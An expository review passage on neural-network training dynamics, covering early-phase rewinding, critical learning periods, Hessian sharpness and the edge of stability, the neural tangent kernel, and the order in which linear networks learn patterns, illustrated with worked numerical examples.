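Subnetworks that combined the weight signs from step 500 with initial magnitudes did no better than those with entirely initial weights, and new random magnitudes gave the same result. Subnetworks with initial signs and the magnitudes from step 500 kept a substantial part of the benefit of using the weights from that step. By step 2,000, keeping only the signs worked about as well as keeping only the magnitudes, though neither matched the unaltered weights. Only 9 per cent of the signs changed between steps 500 and 2,000, so those few changes seem to have been important.

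At step 500, restoring the weights' initial magnitudes did more harm than restoring their initial signs, but it also changed the weights more, by a standard deviation of 0.042 compared with 0.033. This makes the comparison slightly uneven.

*Find A Winning Sign* attributes the failure of copied signs to the normalization layers. Their learned scales start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, and their learned offsets start at 0, so copying their signs transfers almost no information. In its CIFAR-100 tests, a pruned network with random magnitudes and the trained network's signs stayed in the trained network's basin if it also kept the trained normalization values. However, those signs came from the end of training, so the result shows how much information signs contain by then and doesn't overturn the finding about step 500.

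Theory also gives a reason to expect most sign changes early. A weight must come close to zero before it changes sign, and *Sign Lock-In* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a new series of sign changes becomes exponentially unlikely late in training. Later steps then mainly adjust the weights' magnitudes.

### Shuffling and noise

The first 500 steps may simply give each layer a better distribution of weights. If so, shuffling the weights within a layer should do no harm, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution. The table shows the results at step 500. The size of each change is the standard deviation of the differences between the altered and original weights.

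| Shuffle | Size of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Across the whole network | 0.144 | No better than the initial weights |
| Within each layer | 0.143 | No better than the initial weights |
| Within each filter | 0.092 | Slightly better |
| Within each filter, among weights of the same sign | 0.049 | Substantially better |

Shuffling weights within layers was just as harmful at step 2,000 as at step 500. A layer's initial weights are independent random draws, so shuffling them before training would only produce another equally good draw. Within 500 steps, training has made each weight's position matter. Frankle and colleagues conclude that drawing weights from a suitable distribution is unlikely to replace the training needed to reach the rewinding point.

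But the most harmful shuffles also change the weights the most, and any large enough change would do damage. A follow-up experiment therefore added random noise to the weights, in multiples of the standard deviation σ of each layer's initial weights. At step 500, the subnetworks tolerated between 0.5σ and 1σ of noise before losing the benefit of the first 500 steps. At step 2,000, they tolerated 1σ and kept some of the benefit even at 2σ.

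Across all the alterations, larger changes went with lower accuracy. With 26.2 per cent of the weights remaining, the correlation between size and accuracy was −0.672 at step 500 and −0.726 at step 2,000, so size accounts for roughly half of the variation in accuracy (45 and 53 per cent). The reported p-values imply about 14 alterations at each step. The combinations of signs and magnitudes fit the pattern worst, because the changes were similar in size but gave very different accuracies. The size of a change is a fair guide to the damage from shuffling, but it doesn't explain why the magnitudes at step 500 mattered more than the signs.

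### Replacing the first steps with another task

If a network learns to recognize its particular categories in the early phase, training on a different task should not be able to replace that phase. Frankle and colleagues trained the full ResNet-20 on an altered task, then used the resulting weights to initialize normal training and iterative magnitude pruning (IMP).

| Pretraining task | Result |
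|---|---|
| Normal images with random labels | No benefit after up to 10 epochs, and harm after longer training |
| Predicting whether an image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Success after 40 epochs |
| Blurred images with correct labels | Success after 40 epochs |
| Predicting the rotation of blurred images | No benefit at any length tested |

Without the category labels, the network had to train for a quarter of a normal run to produce subnetworks about as good as those from 500 steps (1.25 epochs) of ordinary training. This took about 32 times as long.

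The early phase depends much more on the structure of the images than on the ten categories. Correct labels speed it up considerably, and random labels prevent it. The network can do without either the labels or the fine detail in the images. ResNet-20 could not do without both at once but VGG-13 could, so the requirement differs between architectures. The replacement tasks used the same collection of images, so these results don't show that pretraining on unrelated data would work. They also don't show that rotation prediction produces the same features as ordinary training, only that its weights are as good a starting point for pruning.

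Pretraining helped only when it was applied to the full network. Networks that had already been pruned gained nothing from 40 epochs of pretraining on rotation prediction, and the subnetwork from step 500 became less accurate. Either the weights removed by pruning are useful during this phase, or the pruning mask must suit the pretrained weights.

A small amount of data can also be enough for the early phase. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) repeated this phase on subsets of the training images, keeping the number of steps the same. Random subsets of 4.1 to 28.4 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset, gave starting points at least as good as those from the full dataset. They also ranked images by difficulty, measured as the distance ‖p − y‖ between the predicted probabilities p and the correct answer y, averaged early in training. With two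 categories, a correct prediction at 90 per cent confidence scores 0.14 and a wrong one at 80 per cent confidence scores 1.13. Training on only the easiest images halved the number of steps needed, from 400 to 200 on CIFAR-10, while the hardest images were harmful.

Training on the easiest images still worked when 10 or even 50 per cent of the labels were random, but training on random subsets or the full dataset did not. Mislabelled images usually count as hard, so choosing easy images excludes most of them. Identifying the easy images requires scores from networks that have already had some training, which limits the method's practical use. Shortening learning-rate warmup required images of medium or high difficulty rather than easy ones, which suggests that the early phase involves more than one process.

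### Critical learning periods

In animals, a critical period is a time early in life when a temporary loss of sensory input does permanent harm. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes during this time permanently impairs vision in that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for the same effect in image classifiers.

In one experiment, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images that had been blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. Each network trained on the blurred images for a chosen number of epochs and then on the originals for another 160, so all the networks saw the clear images equally often. Final accuracy fell sharply if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, with up to three times as many errors as in a network that had never seen blurred images.

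In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30 and little or none when it began much later, so the harm from a long blur depends mainly on when it occurs.

Forty to sixty epochs are about 16,000 to 23,000 steps, more than thirty times the 500 steps that rewinding requires. Frankle and colleagues note that critical periods extend well beyond the early phase they studied, so an explanation of that phase may not explain critical periods, or the reverse.

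Networks recovered fully from training on upside-down images or with the category labels swapped. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about natural images from noise, but learns from blurred images that natural images contain no fine detail. The filters in the first layer support this account. If the blur ended too late, they remained smooth, and the network never developed the fine-detail filters that normal training produces.

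The effect was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared in a residual network, in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and with the Adam optimizer.

### Fisher information during the critical period

Achille and colleagues sought an explanation in Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. They used its trace,

tr(F) = E ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖².

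The trace of the Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Researchers estimate it by taking a training image x, drawing a category y at random according to the network's own predicted probabilities, and computing the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights. They then average the gradient's squared length over many images.

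The trace rose sharply early in training, then fell once accuracy was improving only slightly. The network was most sensitive to blur at about the time the trace peaked. The researchers interpret this as the network first memorizing information and then discarding what it doesn't need, after which it can no longer reorganize itself. Their results for separate layers fit this interpretation. Networks normally relied most on their middle layers, but those trained on blurred images relied on higher ones. They partly shifted back to the middle layers if the blur ended early, but not if it ended late.

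The trace may also have fallen simply because the network's predictions became more confident, which can happen even if the network has discarded nothing. For a network with one weight w that predicts one of two categories with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The match between the trace and sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks, because both curves have a single peak and the researchers fitted one to the other with three adjustable parameters.

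### Weight decay early and late

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto applied the same idea to regularization, techniques that help a network perform well on new data. They varied when they applied weight decay and data augmentation (random crops and flips).

Stopping either one after about 100 of 200 epochs had no measurable effect on final accuracy. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late raised the test error of a residual network from 5 to 7 per cent. They also tried weight decay for only 50 epochs at a time:

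| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in accuracy over none |
|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 percentage points |
| 25 to 75 | 1.39 percentage points |
| 50 to 100 | 0.24 percentage points |

Augmentation had no such sharp window and was about equally useful throughout.

These figures may exaggerate the importance of timing. The strength of weight decay at each step is proportional to the learning rate, which fell by 3 per cent per epoch in these runs. In total, weight decay was therefore only 22 per cent as strong from epoch 50 to 100 as from epoch 0 to 50. It still had some effect, since Golatkar and colleagues show that the size of the weights changed noticeably when they switched it on late. A constant learning rate would separate the effect of timing from that of the falling learning rate, but their test with one was inconclusive because the error was almost twice as high as usual.

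Golatkar and colleagues also found that the highest trace of the Fisher information during training had a correlation of 0.92 with final accuracy, whereas in the blur experiments more Fisher information went with worse networks. They acknowledge the conflict and suggest that both too much and too little may be harmful.

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, use critical periods to save computation. They train on three randomly altered copies of each image and track the cosine distance between the current and initial weights. When the growth of this distance slows to a set rate, they reduce the amount of data. They report up to 59.67 per cent less training time with a negligible loss of accuracy. This shows that the extra copies are unnecessary late in training, but not that they are especially valuable early on.

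### Is the damage permanent?

A falling learning rate could also explain much of the blur result. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3 per cent per epoch, so after 60 blurred epochs, training on clear images began at 16 per cent of the initial rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 and reproduced the loss of accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended almost eliminated this loss, and higher restart values gave better recovery.

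Pawlak found the same with warm-starting, in which a network first trains on a small part of the data. Pretraining on 1,000 clear images did more lasting harm than blurring, but resetting the learning rate removed that harm entirely.

This may also explain why pretraining on blurred images for 40 epochs was useful in Frankle and colleagues' test. They then started normal training from the beginning, using the pretrained weights as the initial weights. They also judged the result by how well the network could be pruned, rather than by the full network's accuracy.

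Achille and colleagues had found that a critical period still occurred when the learning rate was constant, but they set it to 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value. Their control shows that a critical period does not require a falling rate, but a rate that is low throughout could also prevent recovery. The best-supported interpretation is that early training on blurred images leaves a network in a state that low learning rates cannot correct and higher ones mostly can.

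Early events can still have lasting effects without any change in the learning rate. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks with no nonlinear functions and two separate pathways from input to output. Suppose the pathways contribute a and b to a feature of strength s. If each has two layers with equal small weights, their equations reduce to

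da/dt = 2a(s − a − b) and db/dt = 2b(s − a − b).

The contributions a and b grow by the same percentage at any moment, so their ratio stays constant while both pathways are learning. If the second pathway is blocked until a is ten times b, the first will end up with ten-elevenths of the feature. Blocking the second pathway after a + b has reached s changes nothing, because no error remains to drive learning. With more layers, the larger contribution grows by a higher percentage than the smaller one, so its advantage widens. This fits the stronger effect of blur in deeper networks.

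In this model, though, the blocked pathway does not reduce the network's accuracy, since a + b still reaches s. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also attributes the effect to an artificial defect in one half of a network, for which the other half compensates. Blur affects the whole network. A second linear model in the same study, which fills in the missing entries of a matrix, is closer to the blur experiment because pretraining on some tasks reduced its performance on later ones.

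### Evidence from larger models

Step counts from the CIFAR-10 experiments don't transfer to language models, because a step covers 128 small images in those experiments and about two million tokens in Pythia. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) both describe a "critical learning phase" in Pythia between about steps 10,000 and 100,000. Here "critical" means that most benchmark scores improve during the phase, and doesn't imply that a temporary problem then would do permanent harm. The first paper changed the order of the training data and found that the models still passed through the same phases, but spent different amounts of time in each.

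*IRIS* (2026) looked for a critical window in a large image model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, by measuring how selectively its units respond to edge orientation at successive checkpoints. This selectivity matured very early in the lower layers, while higher layers gradually lost it. These measurements are evidence about when a feature develops, but the study did not impose a temporary deficit during training, so it cannot show whether the model could have developed the feature later.

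Language learning allows a more direct test because researchers can choose when a model's exposure to each language begins and ends. People usually find a second language harder to learn later in life, and they retain a first language better the longer they have used it. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) found neither pattern in speech models. Longer training on the first language made it more vulnerable to later training on the second. According to the paper, an earlier study also found no such effects in ordinary text models.

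Early exposure can leave structure in a network that performance tests don't detect. *Lost but not erased* (2026) completely stopped speech models' exposure to their first language and found that structure from it persisted and could support later learning, even where no measurable skill remained. The models' capacity to change was fixed throughout, so the order of their experience was enough to produce the effect.

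## What gradients and curvature show over the course of training

CCA and CKA compare two representations, whereas gradients and curvature describe how the loss at a single checkpoint would change if the weights moved slightly. Researchers have measured gradients and curvature throughout training to find out which changes to the weights lower the loss and what limits the step size.

For a small change d to the weights w, the loss is approximately

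L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness.

Even LeNet, with 266,000 weights, has a Hessian of about 71 billion entries, so researchers rarely compute the full matrix. They can approximate its product with a direction v from the gradients at two nearby points, Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w))/ε, where ε is small. The Lanczos algorithm uses a series of these products to estimate the largest eigenvalues. These calculations need only the weights and data, so anyone who has both can measure the curvature of an old checkpoint, or its gradient on a chosen batch.

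### A few steep directions

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2016) computed the Hessian's eigenvalues for small networks before and after training. Many were close to zero, meaning that the loss had almost no curvature in those directions. The size of this near-zero group, called the bulk, reflected how many more weights the network had than it needed, while the largest eigenvalues depended on the data.

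*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reviews this work and its sequel, which found that the number of large eigenvalues often equals the number of categories. It also points out that the networks were small, with at most thousands of weights. One had a single hidden layer of 70 neurons.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, extended the measurements to larger image classifiers, including ResNet-18, and asked where the gradient points. For a task with k categories, they took the k steepest directions, which span the top subspace, and calculated the share of the squared gradient that lies there:

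f = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

Let f be the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the top subspace. If the gradient has length 3 inside that subspace and 1 outside it, f is 9/10. In the networks studied, f started small and soon rose close to 1. About ten directions, out of hundreds of thousands or millions, then contained nearly all of the gradient.

Finding the top eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so for a wider range of networks they measured the cosine of the angle between g and Hg instead. The table shows the average cosine over the last 1,000 steps of short training runs.

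| Data and network | Variation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Learning rate of 0.01 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adam optimizer | 0.89 |
| Points on a sine curve, fully connected | Regression | 0.99 |

If the directions outside the top subspace have no curvature, f is at least the square of the cosine. A cosine of 0.96 then implies that f is at least 0.92, but a cosine of 0.86 implies only that f is at least 0.74. The last row also shows that the effect can occur without categories.

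The subspace spanned by the ten steepest directions also changed little after about the first 100 steps, although individual directions sometimes rotated within it. The next ten directions changed quickly. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in the small, slowly changing top subspace. To first order, a gradient step lowers the loss by η‖g‖², so a step that used only the part of the gradient in that subspace should lower the loss almost as much.

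### Training with and without the steep directions

An experiment from 2024 tested this suggestion by changing the update. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeated it on small image classifiers:

1. Train the network normally for a while.
2. Find the steepest directions at the current weights, and split the gradient into a part along them and a remainder.
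3. Continue training with only one of the two parts.

When training used only the steep part of the gradient, the loss stopped falling, but with only the remainder it followed the same curve as in ordinary training. The continued progress therefore came from the small part of the gradient outside the top subspace.

A narrow valley whose floor slopes gently can produce both results. Suppose the loss is ½(100x² + y²), so the curvature is 100 across the valley and 1 along it. At x = 0.05 and y = 1, the gradient is (5, 1), and the steep direction accounts for 25/26, or 96 per cent, of its squared length. But setting x to 0 lowers the loss only from 0.625 to 0.5. The remaining 80 per cent of the loss comes from y, which steps in the x direction don't change.

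Small batches keep pushing the weights away from the valley floor. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) found that the ten steepest directions of a small classifier almost coincided with the ten directions in which its batch gradients were largest on average. Batch noise therefore pushes the weights mainly across the valley, where even a small displacement produces a large gradient. *DOME* (2025) reports that this alignment appears when batches are small compared with the dataset, and that training on nearly the whole dataset at each step behaves differently. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured gradients on the full training set, but they had trained with small batches, so the weights had already moved off the valley floor.

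The steep part of the update still matters for stability. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steep part and the remainder separately and found that the steep part mainly affected how smoothly training went, while the remainder largely determined how fast it went. When *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* removed the steep part from the first step, training often diverged early at larger learning rates.

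The measurement by Gur-Ari and colleagues has held up, but their suggestion about where learning happens has not. Training can still work in a limited set of directions. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose subspaces according to how a network's final weights depend on its initial ones, and found that confining training to about 1,000 well-chosen dimensions did little harm to the final loss. In that paper, "bulk" refers to directions in which training fails, not to the bulk of the Hessian.

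### The largest stable step

The sharpness sets a limit on the learning rate. Take a loss with one weight, L = ½λx², where λ is the curvature and the minimum is at x = 0. The gradient is λx, so a step with learning rate η gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/η. For a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20.

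| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of error after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

In both cases, the weight jumps from one side of the minimum to the other at every step, but the jumps shrink only when the curvature is below the limit. With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough for divergence. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to the current one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 38 for a learning rate of 0.1 and the common setting β = 0.9.

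### The edge of stability

A network's loss is not quadratic, and its curvature changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below 2/η, a pattern they call progressive sharpening.

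In one run, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached its limit of 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss resumed its fall, with frequent small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. It occurred in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalization, and in a Transformer trained on WikiText-2.

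When the learning rate was reduced from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300. This shows that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down.

Keeping the learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout training would make training very slow. In a simulation of training with infinitesimal steps, the sharpness of a VGG network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable at that sharpness, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16, which is stable only up to a sharpness of 12.5.

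Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically falls at the end of training. As the network assigns higher probability to its correct answers, the second derivative of the loss function shrinks, even if the network's internal computation has changed little.

The sharpness of a checkpoint therefore depends on the learning rate and the network's confidence as well as on what the network has learned. If one run has flatter checkpoints than another, their learning rates are the first thing to compare. A change in curvature partway through a run may also be due to the learning-rate schedule.

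### Small batches and the break-even point

Real training almost always uses small batches. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a model of how curvature develops in that case. They assume that the sharpness rises until training becomes unstable along the steepest direction, and they call the moment when this happens the break-even point. Training is stable as long as

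(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − B) / (B(N − 1)) ≤ 1,

where N is the number of training examples, B is the batch size, and s is the standard deviation of the curvature from one example to another. If the batch contains every example, the second term vanishes and the limit is again 2/η. Smaller batches make the second term larger, which lowers the limit. Suppose η is 0.1, s is 32 and the training set is very large. The highest stable curvature is then about 19.2 for batches of 64 and 16 for batches of 16.

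The model predicts that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch will lower the peak in curvature. It predicts the same for the variation in gradients between batches, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance matrix. The table shows the peaks for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Learning rate | Peak sharpness | Peak gradient variation | Full-batch limit on sharpness |
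|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.27 | 0.68 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 211.17 | 3.30 | 200 |

The network reached these peaks early, at around 60 per cent training accuracy. The learning rate had the same effect on gradient variation in DenseNet on ImageNet and in BERT during fine-tuning.

The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly, but not the exact values. Both sharpness peaks are above the full-batch limit, whereas the model puts the small-batch limit below it. Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated the sharpness on about 5 per cent of the training images, which may explain some of the excess. Cohen and colleagues also found that under small-batch training the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, let alone one predictable from the settings.

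Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that the learning rate used before the break-even point shapes the rest of the run. The effect seems more limited, at least in full-batch training. In the experiment where sharpness rose as soon as the learning rate fell, the high rate had kept sharpness low only while it was in use.

### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic approximation explains why the oscillations start but not why they stop. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) traced the missing effect to the next term in the expansion of the loss, which describes how the curvature itself changes from place to place. A small invented example shows how it works. Let

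L(x, y) = ½yx² − cy,

where c is a positive constant. The curvature in the x direction is y, so y plays the part of the sharpness. A gradient step changes y by η(c − ½x²).

1. While x is close to zero, y rises by about ηc per step, which is progressive sharpening.
2. Once y exceeds 2/η, x starts to oscillate with growing size.
3. When x² exceeds 2c, y begins to fall.
4. Once y is below 2/η, the oscillations shrink, and the cycle starts again.

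With η = 0.1 and c = 0.5, y rises by 0.05 per step when x is near zero and falls by 0.15 per step when x is 2 or −2. The oscillations therefore reduce the curvature that caused them. On average, y stays constant when the mean of x² is 2c.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this idea into a prediction for whole training runs. They average over the oscillations instead of following each one. The average displacement along the steepest direction is zero, but the average of its square, σ², is not. When only one direction is unstable, the smoothed weights follow

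dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where S is the sharpness. The extra term pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They then choose the value of σ² that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η:

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

In the invented example, this gives 2c. They call the resulting smooth path the central flow and extend it to any number of unstable directions and to RMSProp, which is similar to Adam without momentum.

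The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In a small vision Transformer, the central flow stayed close to the real weights long after the sharpness had reached its limit, while the path for infinitesimally small steps moved steadily away. The central flow also correctly predicted the size of the oscillations. The loss along it falls at every point, even when the measured loss goes up and down, so it is a cleaner measure of progress.

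The theory covers only full-batch training. It also assumes progressive sharpening, and neither *Self-Stabilization* nor the later paper explains why networks move towards sharper regions.

### How training on one example affects another

So far, the gradient has been an average over many examples. Comparing the gradients of individual examples shows whether learning one of them helps with another. If the gradients of their losses are g₁ and g₂, a step on the first example changes the loss on the second to approximately

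L₂(w − ηg₁) ≈ L₂(w) − η g₁·g₂.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and g₁ is (3, 1). If g₂ is (1, 2), the dot product is 5 and the step lowers the second loss by 0.05. If g₂ is (−1, 2), the dot product is −1 and the second loss rises by 0.01.

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) named this property stiffness and measured it by the sign or the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They found that while networks were learning features that worked on new data, a step on one example tended to reduce the loss on others in the same category. Once the networks began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero both within and between categories, so a step on one example did little to reduce the loss on others. Both measures ignore the size of the gradients, whereas the raw dot product would fall as the gradients shrink with the loss, even if their directions stayed the same.

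The effect of an example on itself is the dot product of its gradient with itself, which is the gradient's squared length. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) scored each example's importance by the length of its gradient, averaged over several networks early in training. They also introduced the simpler error score ‖p − y‖, which was later used to pick easy images for the early phase. With error scores from a few epochs into training, they could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. They reported that gradient lengths were useful even at initialization.

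Kirsch (2023) confirmed the results for scores taken during training but could not reproduce the one at initialization, where choosing images by gradient length was no better than choosing at random. The scores at initialization mostly tracked the overall size of an image's pixel values, which is plausible because the gradient for the first layer's weights is proportional to the input. Kirsch also found a bug in how the software of the time restored checkpoints, which may explain the original result. The score therefore seems to carry information about an example's importance only after some training.

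### The neural tangent kernel

The dot product of two loss gradients combines two things: how wrong the network is on each example, and how closely its outputs for the two examples are tied together. The neural tangent kernel isolates the second. For a network with one output f, its entry for examples i and j is

Θᵢⱼ = ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. With a loss of ½(f − y)² per example, the dot product of the loss gradients is eᵢeⱼΘᵢⱼ, where e = f − y is the error. A small step on example i therefore changes the output for example j by about −ηeᵢΘᵢⱼ.

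If the kernel stays fixed, its initial value determines the whole course of training, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. This happens in the limit of infinite width if the weights are scaled suitably. How much the kernel changes in a real network therefore measures how far the network's features develop.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning*, found that the kernels of image classifiers changed very quickly at first, then at a slower, steady rate. To test whether the changes were useful, they trained a linear model with the kernel from a given checkpoint. After three or four epochs of the network's training, the kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. After 15 to 45 per cent of training, it did as well as the fully trained network. The fast phase lasted about as long as copies of a run took to become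 stable in the instability test. This fits the view that a network forms many of its features early, though later training still improved the kernel.

The kernel is also related to the sharpness, because with squared loss it has the same eigenvalues, up to scaling, as the matrix that makes up most of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the kernel's largest eigenvalue rose until it levelled off at 2/η. They found that with cross-entropy loss, this eigenvalue kept rising at the end of training while the sharpness fell. This supports their explanation that the sharpness falls late in training because of the loss function rather than the network's features.

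### Splitting a run into modes

Curvature measurements describe one moment in training, while *Mode Dynamics* looks for patterns in the whole series of weight updates. It subtracts each checkpoint from the next, makes the differences the columns of a matrix, and applies a singular value decomposition. The resulting directions, called modes, are combinations of weights that move together in fixed proportions. Each update is exactly the sum of these modes, each scaled by its amplitude at that step.

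The modes with the most movement need not matter most. Suppose a network with two weights makes the updates (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each weight is a mode, and the first has 36/40, or 90 per cent, of the squared movement. After four updates, the first weight is back where it started and the second has moved by 4, so the smaller mode accounts for all the net change. Oscillation across a valley in the loss would produce this pattern if checkpoints were saved close together.

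The paper therefore also ranks modes by their effect on the network's output. For each mode, it calculates how the output would change if the weights moved a unit distance along the mode, multiplies this by the mode's amplitude, and adds up the results over training. In 15 small networks trained to fit a sine curve, the top ten modes reproduced almost all of the accumulated change in output (R² = 0.998 at epoch 20,000). The reconstruction became progressively worse when the effects were fixed at their values at initialization. The effect of a given weight movement on the output therefore depends on the stage of training, as expected if the tangent kernel changes.

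The number of modes involved also depended on the task. In small Transformers, the paper used 1/Σρ² to measure how widely the effect on the output was spread across modes, where ρ is each mode's share of that effect. This equals 4 if four modes contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing.

| Task | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|
| Copying the last content token | 3.8 |
| Induction, or finding the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | 11.0 |
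| Memorizing a random label for each sequence | 13.0 |

All the models reached perfect accuracy on their training sequences, so accuracy could not have shown this difference. But these figures also come from the training sequences, and they don't show whether a model that uses more modes has learned a more general method.

In a separate experiment, suppressing the leading modes while a model trained on the induction task reduced its accuracy on new sequences, but suppressing other directions with a matching amount of movement did not.

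The paper also applies the method to the public checkpoints of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. It reports that a few leading modes, chosen on one set of text, also account for most of the change in output on another. But a run with 154 checkpoints has only 153 differences between consecutive checkpoints, so the method can find at most 153 modes, however many weights the model has. Most of these differences cover 1,000 steps, so they can miss faster movements. Because the decomposition uses the complete run, it can describe how the model changed but cannot predict its next update.

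## Which patterns in the data are learned first

Researchers can calculate exactly the order in which a network without nonlinear functions learns the patterns in its data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that such a network learns the strongest patterns first, each over a short stretch of training. Experiments find that ordinary networks learn simple patterns before complex ones, but the experiments define "simple" in different ways.

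### An exact solution for linear networks

In a linear network with two layers of weights, the two weight matrices multiply into one, so the network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Its training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix.

A pattern here is a link between a combination of inputs and a combination of outputs. A singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and desired outputs gives the patterns, and each singular value s is the strength of one pattern. Suppose a network learns the properties of a sparrow, a trout, an oak and a rose, each with its own input. Four properties are 1 for the animals and −1 for the plants. Two others are 1 for the sparrow, −1 for the trout and 0 for the plants. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 4, and the one between sparrow and trout has a strength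 of 2.

Let a and b be the weights that the first and second layers give to a pattern. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

where the unit of time is the inverse of the learning rate. If a and b start equal, their product u, which is how much of the pattern the network has learned, follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow while u is small, speeds up as u rises, and stops when u reaches s. The network takes a time of ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s) to learn half the pattern from a starting value u₀. The table shows these times for u₀ = 0.01.

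| Strength of pattern | 10 per cent learned | Half learned | 90 per cent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

When the network has learned 90 per cent of the strongest pattern, it has learned only 7 per cent of the weakest. In the example, it separates animals from plants before it separates the sparrow from the trout. Saxe and colleagues compare this with infants, whose concepts also gradually become more specific. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses linear networks to explain how people acquire concepts.

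The order depends on having more than one layer. With a single layer, the equation is du/dt = s − u, and every pattern starting from zero is half learned after 0.69 time units, whatever its strength. With multiple layers, smaller initial weights make the stages more distinct. Starting u at 0.0001 instead of 0.01 increases the gap between the half-learning times for strengths 4 and 1 from 1.5 to 3.3 time units.

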